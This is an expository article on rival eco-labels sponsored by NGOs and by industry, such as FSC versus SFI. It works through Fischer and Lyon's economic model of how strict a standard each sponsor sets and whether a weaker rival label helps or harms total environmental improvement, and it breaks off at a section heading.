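# Competition between industry-sponsored and NGO-sponsored standards and certification labels

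## What are rival labels, and who sponsors them?

A certification label is a mark that a firm may display once an inspection has shown that its product, or the way it is made, meets a published standard. Organic vegetables, dolphin-safe tuna and timber from well-managed forests all carry such marks. Labels are voluntary, unlike legal minimum standards, which keep failing products off the market. A firm that fails a label's standard, or never applies, can still sell its product.

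Every label has a sponsor, the body that sets the standard's requirements. Many sponsors are non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaign for some public benefit, such as the protection of forests. In some industries, producers have responded to an NGO's label by sponsoring their own, typically a less strict one, and the two labels then compete for the same firms. The total number of labels has also grown. The website Ecolabel Index tracked 410 environmental labels when the economists Fischer and Lyon published *Competing Environmental Labels* in 2014. By 2018 the number had passed 450, according to *Which eco-labels deliver what they promise?* by Nicole Darnall, Hyunjung Ji and Matthew Potoski in LSE Business Review.

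### Qualities that buyers cannot check

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. Shoppers can often see before paying whether fruit is fresh, so freshness is a search quality. They learn the taste of a wine by drinking it, so taste is an experience quality. They can't tell by looking at tuna or eating it whether the fishing boat also killed dolphins. That is a credence quality, and a product that people buy partly for such a quality is a credence good. The term comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973).

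The term "credence good" has since acquired two meanings, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes. In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs. A driver cannot tell which parts his car requires, though he can tell afterwards whether it runs. In the second, the buyer knows what she wants, such as tuna caught without harm to dolphins, but never finds out whether she got it. Labels deal mostly with the second kind of good.

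A café that serves bad coffee loses its regulars, and a brand name helps customers remember which sellers to avoid. Neither protects customers who never discover that a product fell short. Bonroy and Constantatos (2014), in their review of the theory, *On the Economics of Labels*, point out that a brand is in effect a label that a firm awards to itself, which is why even firms with well-established brands seek an outside certifier. Some experimental evidence also suggests that reputation does little to discipline sellers. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants, in which sellers knew what each buyer needed and could supply too little. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to the market's efficiency. Those buyers at least learned how well their purchase had served them, whereas a timber buyer learns nothing about the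 forest, so reputation should be even less effective there.

Suppose timber sells for $100 a cubic metre, and buyers would pay $110 if they knew that the logging company had left the trees standing along streams. Leaving them costs one company $4 a cubic metre. If buyers cannot tell which timber was logged this way, all of it sells for $100, and the company would lose $4 by leaving the trees. It therefore cuts them, although both it and its buyers would have liked to trade the more careful timber at a higher price. With a trusted label, the company could charge $110 and make $6 more per cubic metre after paying the $4. A competitor on steeper ground, where leaving the trees costs $15, would still cut them.

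In Fischer and Lyon's notation, which recurs throughout the theory, s is the amount of improvement a firm makes, p(s) is the price buyers will pay when they know s, and θ is the firm's own cost per unit of improvement. A firm with a credible label earns p(s) − θs. Without labels, buyers assume no improvement and pay p(0) whatever the firm does, so it earns p(0) − θs. This is highest when s is zero, so no firm improves.

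All of this presumes that some buyers will pay extra for qualities they cannot see. Bonroy and Constantatos cite several experimental and empirical studies that found some buyers willing to do so, for attributes ranging from "organic" to "no child labor".

Most certifiers set one threshold and check only whether a product reaches it, because measuring and publishing the exact level of improvement behind every product would cost a great deal, and shoppers would struggle to interpret the results.

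### Sponsor, auditor and firm

Certification involves at least three parties, which people often fail to distinguish when they argue about "independent" labels. The sponsor writes the standard. An auditor, which the trade calls a certification body, checks whether a firm complies. The firm changes its practices, submits to the audit and uses the mark. The international standards body ISO calls the sponsor the "scheme owner". Under ISO's definition, which the US standards agency NIST reproduces in *Scheme Owner*, the sponsor can be a trade association, a public authority or even the certification body itself.

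The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a sponsor founded by NGOs, separates standard-setting from certification. According to FSC's *Certification system*, the council sets one standard for forest managers and another for auditors, but issues no certificates. Accredited certification bodies visit the forests and grant, suspend or terminate the certificates. They also set their own fees for the firms they audit, which clearly tempts them to be lenient. Another company, Assurance Services International, therefore checks the auditors every year and can suspend them.

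An industry-sponsored label can use much the same certification process as an NGO-sponsored one. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) began as a project of the American forest-products industry. Under SFI's *Independent Certification Bodies*, a company receives a certificate only after an accredited outside auditor has found that it conforms, with a surveillance audit every year and a full audit every five years. Some of the same firms audit for both SFI and FSC. Bureau Veritas, SGS, SCS and Preferred by Nature appear on SFI's list and among the auditors for India in FSC's *Certification Bodies*. The auditing company NSF offers both inspections as a package, which its *Certifications for Forestry Operations* advertises as saving time and money.

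An outside audit is evidence that a firm has met the standard, but not of how demanding the standard is, which may depend a good deal on who sponsors it. Darnall and her co-authors divide sponsors into industry associations, governments and independent organisations, which include environmental non-profits. Fischer and Lyon leave governments aside and assume that the NGO wants the largest possible total improvement, while the trade association wants the largest possible total profit for the industry's firms. Neither sponsor is trying to make money for itself. Grants and donations fund the NGO, and members' dues fund the association.

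### The terms of the comparison

Stringency, s in the formula above, is how much improvement a standard requires. Adoption is the share of firms, or of an industry's output, certified to the label. A stricter standard reduces adoption because each firm compares the cost of complying with the extra money it can expect, and fewer firms find the higher cost worthwhile.

That extra money is the price premium, p(s) − p(0), the difference between what buyers pay for a product certified to standard s and what they pay for an unlabelled one. In the models, the premium rises with stringency, but at a decreasing rate. In practice, some labels bring a substantial premium while other labelled goods sell for almost the same price as unlabelled ones, and firms sometimes pay for certification even then. Bonroy and Constantatos list this among the field's unsolved puzzles. A premium also depends on buyers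 knowing what the label means. The EU Flower is Europe's most widely recognised eco-label, yet 40% of UK residents surveyed said they did not know its meaning, according to LSE Business Review.

A binary label is pass or fail, while a tiered label has levels, such as silver and gold, so that one sponsor can reward both modest and ambitious firms. Most theory on rival labels begins with binary labels because they are simpler to analyse.

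A rating, unlike a label, is a grade that an outside body gives a firm whether or not the firm asked for it. Everyday usage does not always separate the two. Bonroy and Constantatos count Michelin stars as a label, although restaurants do not apply for them. European Union law distinguishes ratings from labels more clearly. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005*, which governs ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, defines such a rating as an opinion or score based on "an established methodology and a defined ranking system of rating categories", as quoted in Mondaq's *New EU Regulation on ESG Ratings*. The regulation exempts labels that do not disclose a rating. It also exempts ratings that serve only a certification process, according to the list of exemptions at EU Monitor.

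The sponsor of a label has to persuade firms to join. If a firm has no label, it may have failed the audit, found the standard too expensive, or never heard of it. An unsolicited rating doesn't require the firm's agreement, so it can give a bad grade to a firm that would have preferred not to be rated, as outside groups now do when they rate the safety practices of AI developers.

### The sponsor's dilemma

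Because sponsors need willing firms, they face a dilemma that the political scientists Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore described in 2007. In Fischer and Lyon's restatement, only a small fraction of an industry can meet a strict standard, while a standard that most mainstream firms can meet may be too loose to improve much overall. Cashore's *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets* (2015) advises against setting requirements so high that the first firms to join suffer a serious competitive disadvantage, or so low that the exercise is meaningless.

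Total improvement is roughly stringency multiplied by adoption. Suppose, with invented figures, that an industry has 100 equal firms. A standard that requires 10 units of improvement from each firm attracts 10 firms, for a total of 100 units. One that requires 1 unit attracts 90 firms, for a total of 90. One that requires 4 units attracts 40 firms, for a total of 160. A sponsor that knew these numbers would choose the middle standard, so the dilemma does not make labels futile. But even the best compromise leaves 60 firms doing nothing and requires only 4 units from a few firms that would have managed 10.

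*Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) summarises Bernstein and Cashore's account of how the bind tightens over time. The first firms to join are easy to recruit because they already meet most of the criteria or because campaigners have shamed or boycotted them. The remaining firms probably face higher costs, and where buyers offer no premium, these firms will not join until the sponsor relaxes the standard. If the sponsor refuses, the label will probably stay in a niche, and the industry may write its own standard. The two standards may later converge as firms learn and public attention grows, but they may also stay apart, or a government may regulate.

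A label that tightens its standards risks losing companies' support. Cashore reports that leading forest companies in British Columbia eventually withdrew their support for the FSC when its standards became much tougher than public rules that were already fairly strict.

The dilemma matters mainly to sponsors who want to change a whole industry through the market. Cashore describes another strategy, in which a sponsor keeps a very demanding label for a minority of firms and hopes that governments will copy it into law. Green building councils have had some success this way, with cities using their models in building codes. Low adoption by firms does little harm to this strategy, but Cashore warns that its supporters have to work out what would move politicians to act.

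For the sponsors who do want the whole industry, the dilemma has a further consequence, and Fischer and Lyon take it as their starting point. Whichever way the first sponsor leans, it leaves room for a rival on the other side. A strict label leaves behind a large body of firms that would accept something easier. A lax one leaves a few firms that could do far more and have no way of proving it. In the best-known cases the strict label came from an NGO or non-profit, and industry backed the easier alternative:

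- In North American forestry, the FSC, which a coalition of NGOs founded, faces the SFI, which the American Forest and Paper Association created.
- Internationally, the FSC's rival is the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an umbrella body that endorses the SFI and other labels.
- In construction, the non-profit US Green Building Council sponsors the LEED standard for buildings, and a coalition of industry groups promotes the weaker Green Globes.

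The weaker label in such a pair can help or hurt. In the earlier example of an industry of 100 firms, a strict label demands 10 units and has 10 members. Suppose a trade association now offers a label that demands 2 units, and 30 firms that had been doing nothing sign up, which adds 60 units. Some members of the strict label then switch to the weaker one because it takes much less effort, and each switch subtracts 8 units. The industry still ends up 20 units better than before if five members switch, but 4 units worse if eight do, even though 40 firms now carry a label instead of 10.

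The effect of a rival label depends on which label, if any, each firm chooses when two are available, and on whether the two together lead to more improvement than the stricter one would have alone.

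## How strict a standard does each sponsor set when its label is the only one?

Fischer and Lyon first work out how strict a standard an NGO or a trade association would set if it were the only sponsor in the market. They start there because whether a rival label does any good depends on what the first label would have achieved alone.

The industry in the model has a very large number of small firms, which differ only in θ, the cost of a unit of improvement. This cost includes both certification and changes to how the firm works. The sponsor knows how costs are spread across firms but not what any particular firm's cost is, so it can't ask more of the firms that could do more. It announces one standard and sees which firms apply.

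### Which firms apply

Certification pays when a firm's earnings with the label, p(s) − θs, are more than the p(0) it would get without one. That is the same as saying that θ is below a cutoff, t:

t = (p(s) − p(0)) / s

The cutoff is the price premium divided by the amount of improvement, or what buyers pay per unit. Because the premium grows more slowly than the standard, t falls as the standard rises. Suppose the premium is ln(1 + s), the natural logarithm of 1 + s. A standard of 1 then attracts every firm with a cost below 0.69, a standard of 4 only those below 0.40, and a standard of 9 only those below 0.26. In general, the cutoff moves at the rate

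dt/ds = (p′(s) − t) / s

where p′(s) is the extra money buyers would pay for one more unit of improvement. One more unit is always worth less to them than the average unit so far, which is t. The rate is therefore negative, and a stricter standard always loses some firms.

### What each sponsor does about it

Write F(t) for the share of firms with costs below t, and f(t) for the density of firms right at t. The NGO wants the largest total improvement, sF(t). If it tightens the standard slightly, every firm that stays improves a little more, which is a gain in proportion to F(t). The firms just under the cutoff drop out, and each takes all of its s units with it. The NGO should go on tightening until the loss has caught up with the gain:

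F(t) + s · f(t) · dt/ds = 0

Substituting the formula for dt/ds and rearranging gives the NGO's rule:

p′(s) = t − F(t)/f(t)

The trade association instead adds up the profits of all firms, with and without the label. Its total is

∫ (p(s) − θs) f(θ) dθ + p(0)(1 − F(t))

with the integral running over the certified firms, from the lowest cost up to t. When the association tightens its standard, each certified firm receives p′(s) more per unit and spends θ more. Some firms drop out here too, but a firm at the cutoff was earning exactly p(0) with the label, so it loses nothing by giving the label up. Only the effect on the remaining firms counts, and the association's rule is

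∫ (p′(s) − θ) f(θ) dθ = 0

The association sets its standard where p′(s), the extra amount buyers would pay for one more unit of improvement, equals what that unit costs the average certified firm. Any further improvement would cost that firm more than buyers would pay for it.

The NGO usually sets a stricter standard because it does not count that cost. But it has a reason for leniency that the association lacks, because when a firm drops out, real improvement is lost while the industry's profit barely changes. The NGO's standard is stricter only if its indifference to cost outweighs its reluctance to lose firms.

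### A worked example

Fischer and Lyon work through a case in which the premium is ln(1 + s) and costs are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. The density is then 1, and F(t) is t − 0.1. The NGO's rule reduces to p′(s) = t − (t − 0.1) = 0.1. Since p′(s) is 1/(1 + s), the NGO sets a standard of 9. For the association, the average cost of the certified firms is halfway between 0.1 and t, so its standard must satisfy 1/(1 + s) = (t + 0.1)/2. Solving this numerically gives a standard of about 2.16.

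| | NGO's label | Association's label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (s) | 9 | 2.16 |
| Price premium | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| Share of firms certified | 15.6% | 43.2% |
| Total improvement | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| Industry profit above the unlabelled level | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The standards, prices and shares come from Fischer and Lyon's paper. The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from its model. Total improvement is s times the share certified, and the gain in profit is s(t − 0.1)²/2. Both are averages over every firm in the industry, including those that do nothing.

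The NGO's label produces 1.5 times as much improvement as the industry association's, with roughly a third as many firms. Both labels raise the industry's profit compared with having no label, but the increase is nearly twice as large under the association's label.

The gap between the NGO's standard of 9 and the association's 2.16 depends heavily on the assumption that the lowest cost is 0.1. When costs are evenly spread, the NGO's rule sets p′(s) equal to the cost of the cheapest firm in the industry, so that one firm determines the standard. If costs ran from 0.05 to 1.05 instead, the NGO would raise its standard to 19, while the association would raise its own only to about 2.8. As the lowest cost approaches zero, the NGO's standard rises without limit and the NGO relies on a single firm for all the improvement. Fischer and Lyon set the minimum at 0.1 to avoid this. They add that if each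 further unit of improvement cost a firm more than the last, or if there were a limit to how much a firm could improve, the NGO would choose a lower standard and spread the work over more firms. The example is therefore better evidence that the NGO is stricter than of how much stricter it is.

### When the association could be stricter

Fischer and Lyon's first proposition is that the NGO always sets the stricter standard if the density of costs, f, is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of f, plotted against cost, never bends upwards. The number of firms at each cost can then have at most one peak, and it can't rise at an increasing percentage rate as cost increases. The uniform, normal and exponential distributions are all log-concave.

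The reason for the condition is clearer if the NGO takes over the association's label and considers tightening it slightly. It would gain F(t) from the firms that stay and lose f(t) times the gap between the cutoff and the average cost of the certified firms. In the worked example, the gain is 0.43 and the loss is 0.22, so the NGO tightens the standard. The loss could exceed the gain only if a great many firms were just under the cutoff and would all leave when the standard tightened.

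The proof requires only that the gap between the cutoff and the average certified firm widens as the cutoff rises, which is a weaker condition than log-concavity. *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) lists which common distributions have this property. The lognormal and the Pareto, which both have a long tail of expensive firms, have it even though their densities are not log-concave. Any distribution in which firms become rarer as cost rises also has it. The arc-sine distribution, which concentrates firms at the two ends of the range, does not.

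The industry's label can be the stricter one when firms fall into two groups with different costs. In an example with invented costs, 8 of 100 firms can improve for 0.5 a unit and the other 92 for 0.9, and the premium is ln(1 + s) as before. An NGO could set the standard as high as 2.51 if it accepted losing the 92 high-cost firms, and it would get about 20 units of improvement from the other 8. At a standard of 0.23, all 100 firms would join and improve by a total of 23 units, so the NGO chooses 0.23. The industry association prefers a standard of 1, which only the 8 low-cost firms will meet, because it adds about 1.5 to the industry's profit, while the best standard that every firm would accept adds less than 1. The industry's label is then more than four times as strict as the NGO's but produces only 8 units of improvement.

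Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, prove a similar result for a different model with two types of firm. In their model, the price of labelled goods falls as more firms certify. This gives the association another motive for strictness, because shutting out high-cost firms keeps labelled goods scarce. Its standard can then be stricter than the NGO's, so a strict standard does not prove that a sponsor is public-spirited. But in any version of the model, the association's label protects the environment less, because the NGO picks whichever standard gives the most protection.

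### Do sponsors have these aims?

All these results depend on the aims that Fischer and Lyon give the two sponsors. Much of the economics of certification assumes instead that certifiers are businesses. In the standard reference, Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), a monopoly certifier inspects sellers and decides what to tell buyers. In a range of settings, its most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Asseyer and Weksler (2024) build on this approach in *Certification Design with Common Values*, where a profit-maximising certifier also leaves buyers only partly informed.

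Fischer and Lyon reject Lizzeri's model for environmental labels because the sponsors of these labels publish a standard in advance, instead of inspecting first and then choosing what to disclose. They also reject the model's profit-seeking certifier, which they call "sharply at odds with reality" in their 2016 paper. They argue that industry sponsors work for the firms they certify, and that NGO sponsors are typically close to bankruptcy, which is hard to reconcile with a monopolist collecting most of the gains.

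A count by type of sponsor partly supports them. Of 363 eco-labels in 2009, non-profits ran 209, industry groups 59, governments 53 and for-profit companies 42, according to Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* (2014). Lizzeri's model, in which the certifier reveals almost nothing, is also a poor fit for labels meant to change behaviour. His result holds where quality is already fixed, as *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out, but the certifier must reveal more when firms need a reason to improve.

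The claim about bankruptcy now looks wrong, at least for the largest NGO-style sponsors. The Forest Stewardship Council's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) show revenue of $81.0 million for 2024, of which $69.9 million came from annual administration fees and $49,000 from donations. Its net assets were $55.8 million, up from $14.3 million ten years earlier. Similarly, the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which runs a label for wild-caught fish, had an income of £36.9 million in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025-2026*. Companies that paid to use its logo supplied 93.2% of that, and donations and legacies supplied 1.9%.

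In Fischer and Lyon's model, outside funding means that a sponsor's income does not depend on how many firms certify, but these two organisations' income does. This gives them a reason to care about the number and size of the firms they certify, whereas the model's NGO never cares about either for its own sake. It does not make them profit-maximisers, since a charity can collect fees and spend them on its mission, and the MSC reports spending nearly all of its income.

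The worked example gives some idea of how much mixed motives would matter. All figures in the table below are calculated from Fischer and Lyon's formulas, with the same premium and spread of costs.

| What the sponsor wants | Standard | Firms certified | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most improvement (the model's NGO) | 9 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Improvement and industry profit, weighted equally | 7.8 | 17.9% | 1.39 |
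| The most improvement, with at least a quarter of firms certified | 5.2 | 25% | 1.31 |
| The most income from a small percentage of labelled sales | 2.7 | 38.5% | 1.04 |
| The most industry profit (the model's association) | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| The most income from a flat fee that it sets itself | 2.16 | 21.6% | 0.47 |
| Whatever a majority of firms would vote for | 0.67 | 66.6% | 0.44 |

An NGO that also cares about firms' profits sets a standard between those of the two pure types, as Fischer and Lyon note for a government with both aims. An NGO that needs a quarter of the industry as paying members has to cut its standard from 9 to about 5.2. It loses little by doing so, because the extra members make up for most of what each firm no longer does. Making fee income the goal does more damage. A sponsor that took a share of labelled sales and wanted only to maximize that income would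 choose a standard much closer to the association's than to the NGO's. If the fee were instead a small flat sum per firm, income would depend only on the number of members, and the sponsor would earn the most with a standard barely above zero.

A monopolist that chose both the standard and a flat fee would set the standard at 2.16, as the association does. In this example, the most it can collect is always half of what firms would have gained from a free label, so it would choose the standard that maximizes that gain. But the fee keeps out half of the firms that would otherwise have joined, and the improvement they would have made is lost.

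Donors who judge a label by the area of forest or the number of boats it covers would favour a looser standard, while those who dislike compromise would favour a stricter one. At the Forest Stewardship Council and the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), donations are now so small that neither group has much financial leverage. The MSC says in *Our funding and finances* that licence fees have become increasingly important over the past 20 years, so a model with outside funding may well suit a young label better than an established one.

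Trade associations also have mixed aims, because their members disagree. In the example, firms with costs below about 0.17 would earn more under the NGO's standard of 9 than under the association's 2.16. The median firm, with a cost of 0.6, would prefer a standard of only 0.67, and the association would adopt it if each firm had one vote. Total improvement would then be less than half of what the profit-maximising association achieves, and the industry's profit would fall from 0.20 to 0.15. If the lowest-cost firms ran the association, they would push for a stricter standard. The firm with the lowest cost would choose 9, the same standard as the NGO.

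## What happens when an industry label enters against an NGO label?

When there is only one label, a firm can either adopt it or go without. Fischer and Lyon next add a second label and let each sponsor choose its standard in response to the other's. The firms, costs and buyers stay the same. Each sponsor still offers one pass-or-fail standard, and the premium for a label still depends only on how strict that label is.

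### How firms choose between two labels

Suppose the NGO's standard is s and the association offers a weaker one, r. The cutoff between the weaker label and no label is the same as for a sole label:

v = (p(r) − p(0)) / r

The strict label now has to pay better than the weak one, and not merely better than nothing. It does so for firms with costs below

u = (p(s) − p(r)) / (s − r)

which is the extra premium divided by the extra improvement. Each further unit of improvement earns less than the one before, so u is always lower than v. The lowest-cost firms take the strict label, firms with costs between u and v take the weak one, and the rest take neither.

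The table below applies this to four firms in the worked example, where the premium is ln(1 + s) and costs are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. The NGO ends up choosing a standard of 9, and the association ends up choosing 1.529.

| Firm's cost per unit | Gain from strict label | Gain from weak label | Choice with NGO label only | Choice with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.70 | Strict | Strict |
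| 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.59 | Strict | Weak |
| 0.40 | −1.30 | 0.32 | None | Weak |
| 0.80 | −4.90 | −0.30 | None | None |

Critics of industry labels worry about firms like the one with a cost of 0.22, which made money under the strict label but makes nearly twice as much under the weak one by doing a sixth of the work. Defenders point to firms like the one with a cost of 0.40, which did nothing until the weak label was available.

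If the NGO tightens its standard, some of its members move to the association's weaker label, but the total number of labelled firms stays the same. If the association tightens its standard, fewer firms certify overall, and some of the NGO's members switch to the association's label. They switch because a firm undecided between the two labels would prefer a standard somewhere in between, and tightening brings the association's standard closer to it. The NGO therefore loses more members to a slightly weaker label than to a much weaker one. It would keep 6.8% of firms if the association entered at 2.16, the standard the association would set on its own, but it keeps 8.4% with the association at 1.529.

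### Why the association goes lower than before

The association fits its standard to the average cost of its members: the higher that cost, the laxer the standard. When its label is the only one, the members include the industry's lowest-cost firms, which would like a strict standard and pull the average down. The NGO's label takes those firms away. In the worked example, the average cost of the association's members rises from 0.316 to 0.395, and its standard falls from 2.16 to 1.529. (The paper's summary table prints 1.629, but only 1.529 fits the paper's formula and the price listed beside it.)

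Firms with costs between about 0.18 and 0.35 keep the association's label but earn less than they would have under the old standard. Firms with costs between 0.53 and 0.61 gain because they can now afford a label. The association accepts these losses because the industry's total profit goes up.

Fischer and Lyon prove that an association that undercuts the NGO always sets a lower standard than it would if its label were the only one. If the NGO's label is so lax that the association prefers to go above it, the association sets a stricter standard than it would alone, because its higher-cost members now adopt the NGO's label instead. In a January 2008 draft, Fischer and Lyon had concluded that the association loosens its standard in both cases, but they corrected this in the published paper.

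The association's best reply is to set its standard above the NGO's when the NGO's is low, and below it when the NGO's is high. By calculation from the paper's formulas, the switch in the worked example comes when the NGO's standard is about 2.06. At that point the association's best reply drops from about 5.1 to about 0.66. It then rises as the NGO gets stricter, reaching 1.529 when the NGO's standard is 9. A strict NGO label attracts only a few low-cost firms, so the association's membership, and hence its standard, stays closer to what it would have been without a rival. Above the switch point, an NGO that softens its label to keep members should therefore expect the association to soften too.

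### Why the NGO may tighten or loosen

The NGO still wants the largest total improvement, and it counts what firms do under the association's label as well as its own. That total is

r · F(v) + (s − r) · F(u)

Every labelled firm does at least r, the industry association's standard, and the NGO's members do a further s − r to meet the NGO's standard, s. The NGO would never copy the association's standard, because with a slightly higher one, a few firms would do more and none would give up certification.

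If the NGO tightens its standard a little, it gains F(u) from the members who stay and loses f(u) · (u − p′(s)) from those who move to the weak label. A sole label faces the same two terms, but here the cutoff has dropped from t to u because the rival has taken some members. The gain is smaller because fewer members remain. The loss is usually smaller too, and the NGO's response depends on which has shrunk more.

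If firms' costs are evenly spread, both shrink by the same amount, so the NGO stays at 9. If there are more firms at higher costs, fewer are near the new, lower cutoff than near the old one. Few members would then leave if the NGO tightened, so it tightens. If there are fewer firms at higher costs, the NGO loosens. Where firms cluster around one typical cost, Fischer and Lyon find that the NGO responds to a slightly stricter rival by tightening if all its members have lower costs than the typical firm, and by loosening if some have higher costs.

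### Normal and reverse equilibria

The two sponsors are in equilibrium when neither would change its standard given the other's. In their 2016 paper, Fischer and Lyon call the outcome "normal" if the NGO has the stricter label and "reverse" if the association does.

The worked example has only a normal equilibrium. Whatever the association does, the NGO gets the most improvement from a standard of 9, and the association's best reply to 9 is 1.529. With other cost distributions and premiums, Fischer and Lyon had to search by computer. They found a normal equilibrium every time and a reverse one only sometimes. In one reverse case they plot, the association's strict standard is lower than the NGO's in the normal equilibrium, and the NGO's lax standard is higher than the association's, so the two standards are closer together.

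Where both equilibria exist, the model does not determine which will occur. It may depend on who moves first or where the standards start. The two sponsors never both preferred the reverse equilibrium. In the plotted case only the association preferred it, and in some other cases only the NGO did. Fischer and Lyon knew of no real market in a reverse equilibrium, and they set it aside when analyzing the effects of rivalry.

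### Firms lost and firms gained

The association's label brings in idle firms but also draws others away from the strict label. Fischer and Lyon split the net effect into three parts. Write s₀ for the NGO's standard before the association enters and t for the cutoff that went with it. As long as the NGO does not gain members when the rival arrives, total improvement changes by

(s − s₀) · F(u) − (s₀ − r) · (F(t) − F(u)) + r · (F(v) − F(t))

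- **Changed stringency.** The firms that stay with the NGO do more if it tightens and less if it loosens.
- **Firms lost to the weaker label.** Each firm that switches used to do s₀ and now does only r, so this part is always a loss.
- **New adopters.** Each firm that had no label and joins the association's adds r.

In the worked example, the NGO doesn't change its standard, so the first part is zero. About 7.2% of the industry switches from the NGO's standard of 9 to the association's standard of 1.529, which lowers average improvement across the industry by 0.537 units. About 35.1% of the industry newly adopts the association's label, which raises the average by 0.537 units and exactly offsets the loss.

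| | NGO label only | Both labels |
|---|---|---|
| NGO's standard | 9 | 9 |
| Association's standard | – | 1.529 |
| Firms with the NGO's label | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Firms with the association's label | – | 42.3% |
| Firms with no label | 84.4% | 49.3% |
| Total improvement | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| What the improvement costs firms | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Industry profit above the unlabelled level | 0.11 | 0.22 |

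The standards and labelled shares are from Fischer and Lyon, and the last three rows follow from their model. The number of labelled firms more than triples, but the total environmental improvement stays the same. It also costs 45% more to produce, because some of the work moves from firms that can do it cheaply to firms with higher costs. Profit still doubles, because buyers will pay more in total for a small improvement in many products than for a large one in a few.

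Even if an industry association had the only label, adding an NGO label would raise the industry's profit from 0.20 to 0.22. About three-quarters of that increase would come without any change in the association's standard of 2.16, because the lowest-cost firms could choose a label that suits them better. Fischer and Lyon prove that this rivalry always raises industry profit. A government that cares about profits as well as the environment might therefore reasonably tolerate an industry label that somewhat reduces total environmental improvement.

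The environmental effect of a second label depends on who entered first. An NGO that enters after the industry association will offer a label only if it increases total environmental improvement, which rises from 0.94 to 1.40 in the worked example. A second label can harm the environment only when the industry's label joins the NGO's.

### Why the two effects cancel in the example

The exact balance is no accident of the numbers. Fischer and Lyon prove that it holds whenever costs are evenly spread. Let the lowest cost be c and the range of costs have a width of 1, as in the example. Then F(u) = u − c and F(v) = v − c, and total improvement is

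(s − r)(u − c) + r(v − c)

By the definitions of the cutoffs, (s − r)u equals p(s) − p(r), and rv equals p(r) − p(0). When these are substituted, every term in r drops out, leaving

p(s) − p(0) − cs

The association's standard does not appear in this expression, so any weaker label, even a badly chosen one, would leave the total unchanged. In the example, the total is 2.303 − 0.9, or 1.403, whether the association's standard is 0.5 or 5.

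The expression also equals the extra profit of the lowest-cost firm. A firm that makes s units of improvement earns s more for every unit by which its cost is lower. Because costs are spread evenly across firms, adding up improvement from the highest-cost firm to the lowest-cost firm gives the lowest-cost firm's extra profit. That firm takes the NGO's label whether or not there is a rival label, so neither its profit nor the total improvement changes when a rival enters.

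Li (2016), in *Competing eco-labels and product market competition*, also finds that an industry label can leave the environmental benefit unchanged, though for a different reason. The model has two competing firms, and the NGO sets its standard first. If the cost of producing each item rises fast enough with quality, the most profitable standard for the industry is the one the NGO would have set alone.

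Real industries will rarely have perfectly even costs, so "no effect" is better read as the dividing line between help and harm. The cutoff formulas also show what puts an industry on one side or the other. If the NGO keeps its standard,

(s − r) · (t − u) = r · (v − t)

The left side is the amount each switching firm stops doing, multiplied by the width of the range of costs in which firms switch. The right side is the amount each new adopter starts doing, multiplied by the width of the range in which firms newly adopt. The two sides are always equal, so entry helps if firms are more densely concentrated in the new adopters' range than in the switchers' range, and harms if they are less so. In the example, firms switch if their costs are between 0.184 and 0.256 and newly adopt if they are between 0.256 and 0.607. Each switching firm does 7.47 units less and each new adopter adds only 1.53,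 so the rival has to bring in almost five idle firms to offset each one it takes from the NGO.

### Two industries of six firms

In an invented example that is not from the paper, two industries have six firms each. For simplicity, the standards stay at 9 and 1.529 in both, although sponsors that knew these firms' costs would choose somewhat different ones.

| | Many low-cost firms | Mostly high-cost firms |
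|---|---|---|
| Firms' costs | 0.15, 0.20, 0.24, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 |
| Firms with the NGO's label before entry | 3 | 1 |
| Total improvement before entry | 27 | 9 |
| Firms that switch to the weaker label | 2 | 0 |
| Firms that newly adopt a label | 3 | 5 |
| Total improvement after entry | 16.6 | 16.6 |

The industry label's entry cuts the total by more than a third in the industry where many firms have low costs and nearly doubles it in the one where most have high costs. After entry, both industries have one firm under the strict label and five under the weak one, so a count of certificates would not show whether the weak label had done good or harm. Judging that requires knowing what the five firms were doing before entry, or what they would be doing without the weak label.

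In Fischer and Lyon's model, the NGO has already chosen the best single standard, so a rival label can improve on it only because two standards together can sometimes achieve more than one can. Arguments about labels often overlook the NGO's initial choice. Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, a practitioner's reply to Lyon, compares a hypothetical strict label that achieves 80 units of improvement at each of 5 companies, for a total of 400, with an easier label that achieves 40 units at each of 20 companies, for a total of 800. The easier label achieves more even if all five companies with the strict label switch to it. But an NGO that wanted the largest total would have set its own standard at 40 to begin with.

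The article argues more convincingly that nothing is lost if the greenest companies abandon a label that no longer sets them apart, because it expects them to keep behaving well. In the model, however, a firm that switches labels immediately cuts its improvement from 9 to 1.529, since buyers no longer pay for the rest. If real firms kept up their old practices after switching, the second part of the decomposition would be zero and a rival label could do little harm. But the strict label would then have had little effect on those firms, because they would have behaved well without it.

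The possibility of switching also separates this model from the one in Ben Youssef and Abderrazak's *Multiplicity of eco-labels, competition, and the environment* (2009), which has two firms and allows only one to use each label. In that earlier model, a second label always improves environmental protection as long as buyers are fully informed.

### What the simulations found

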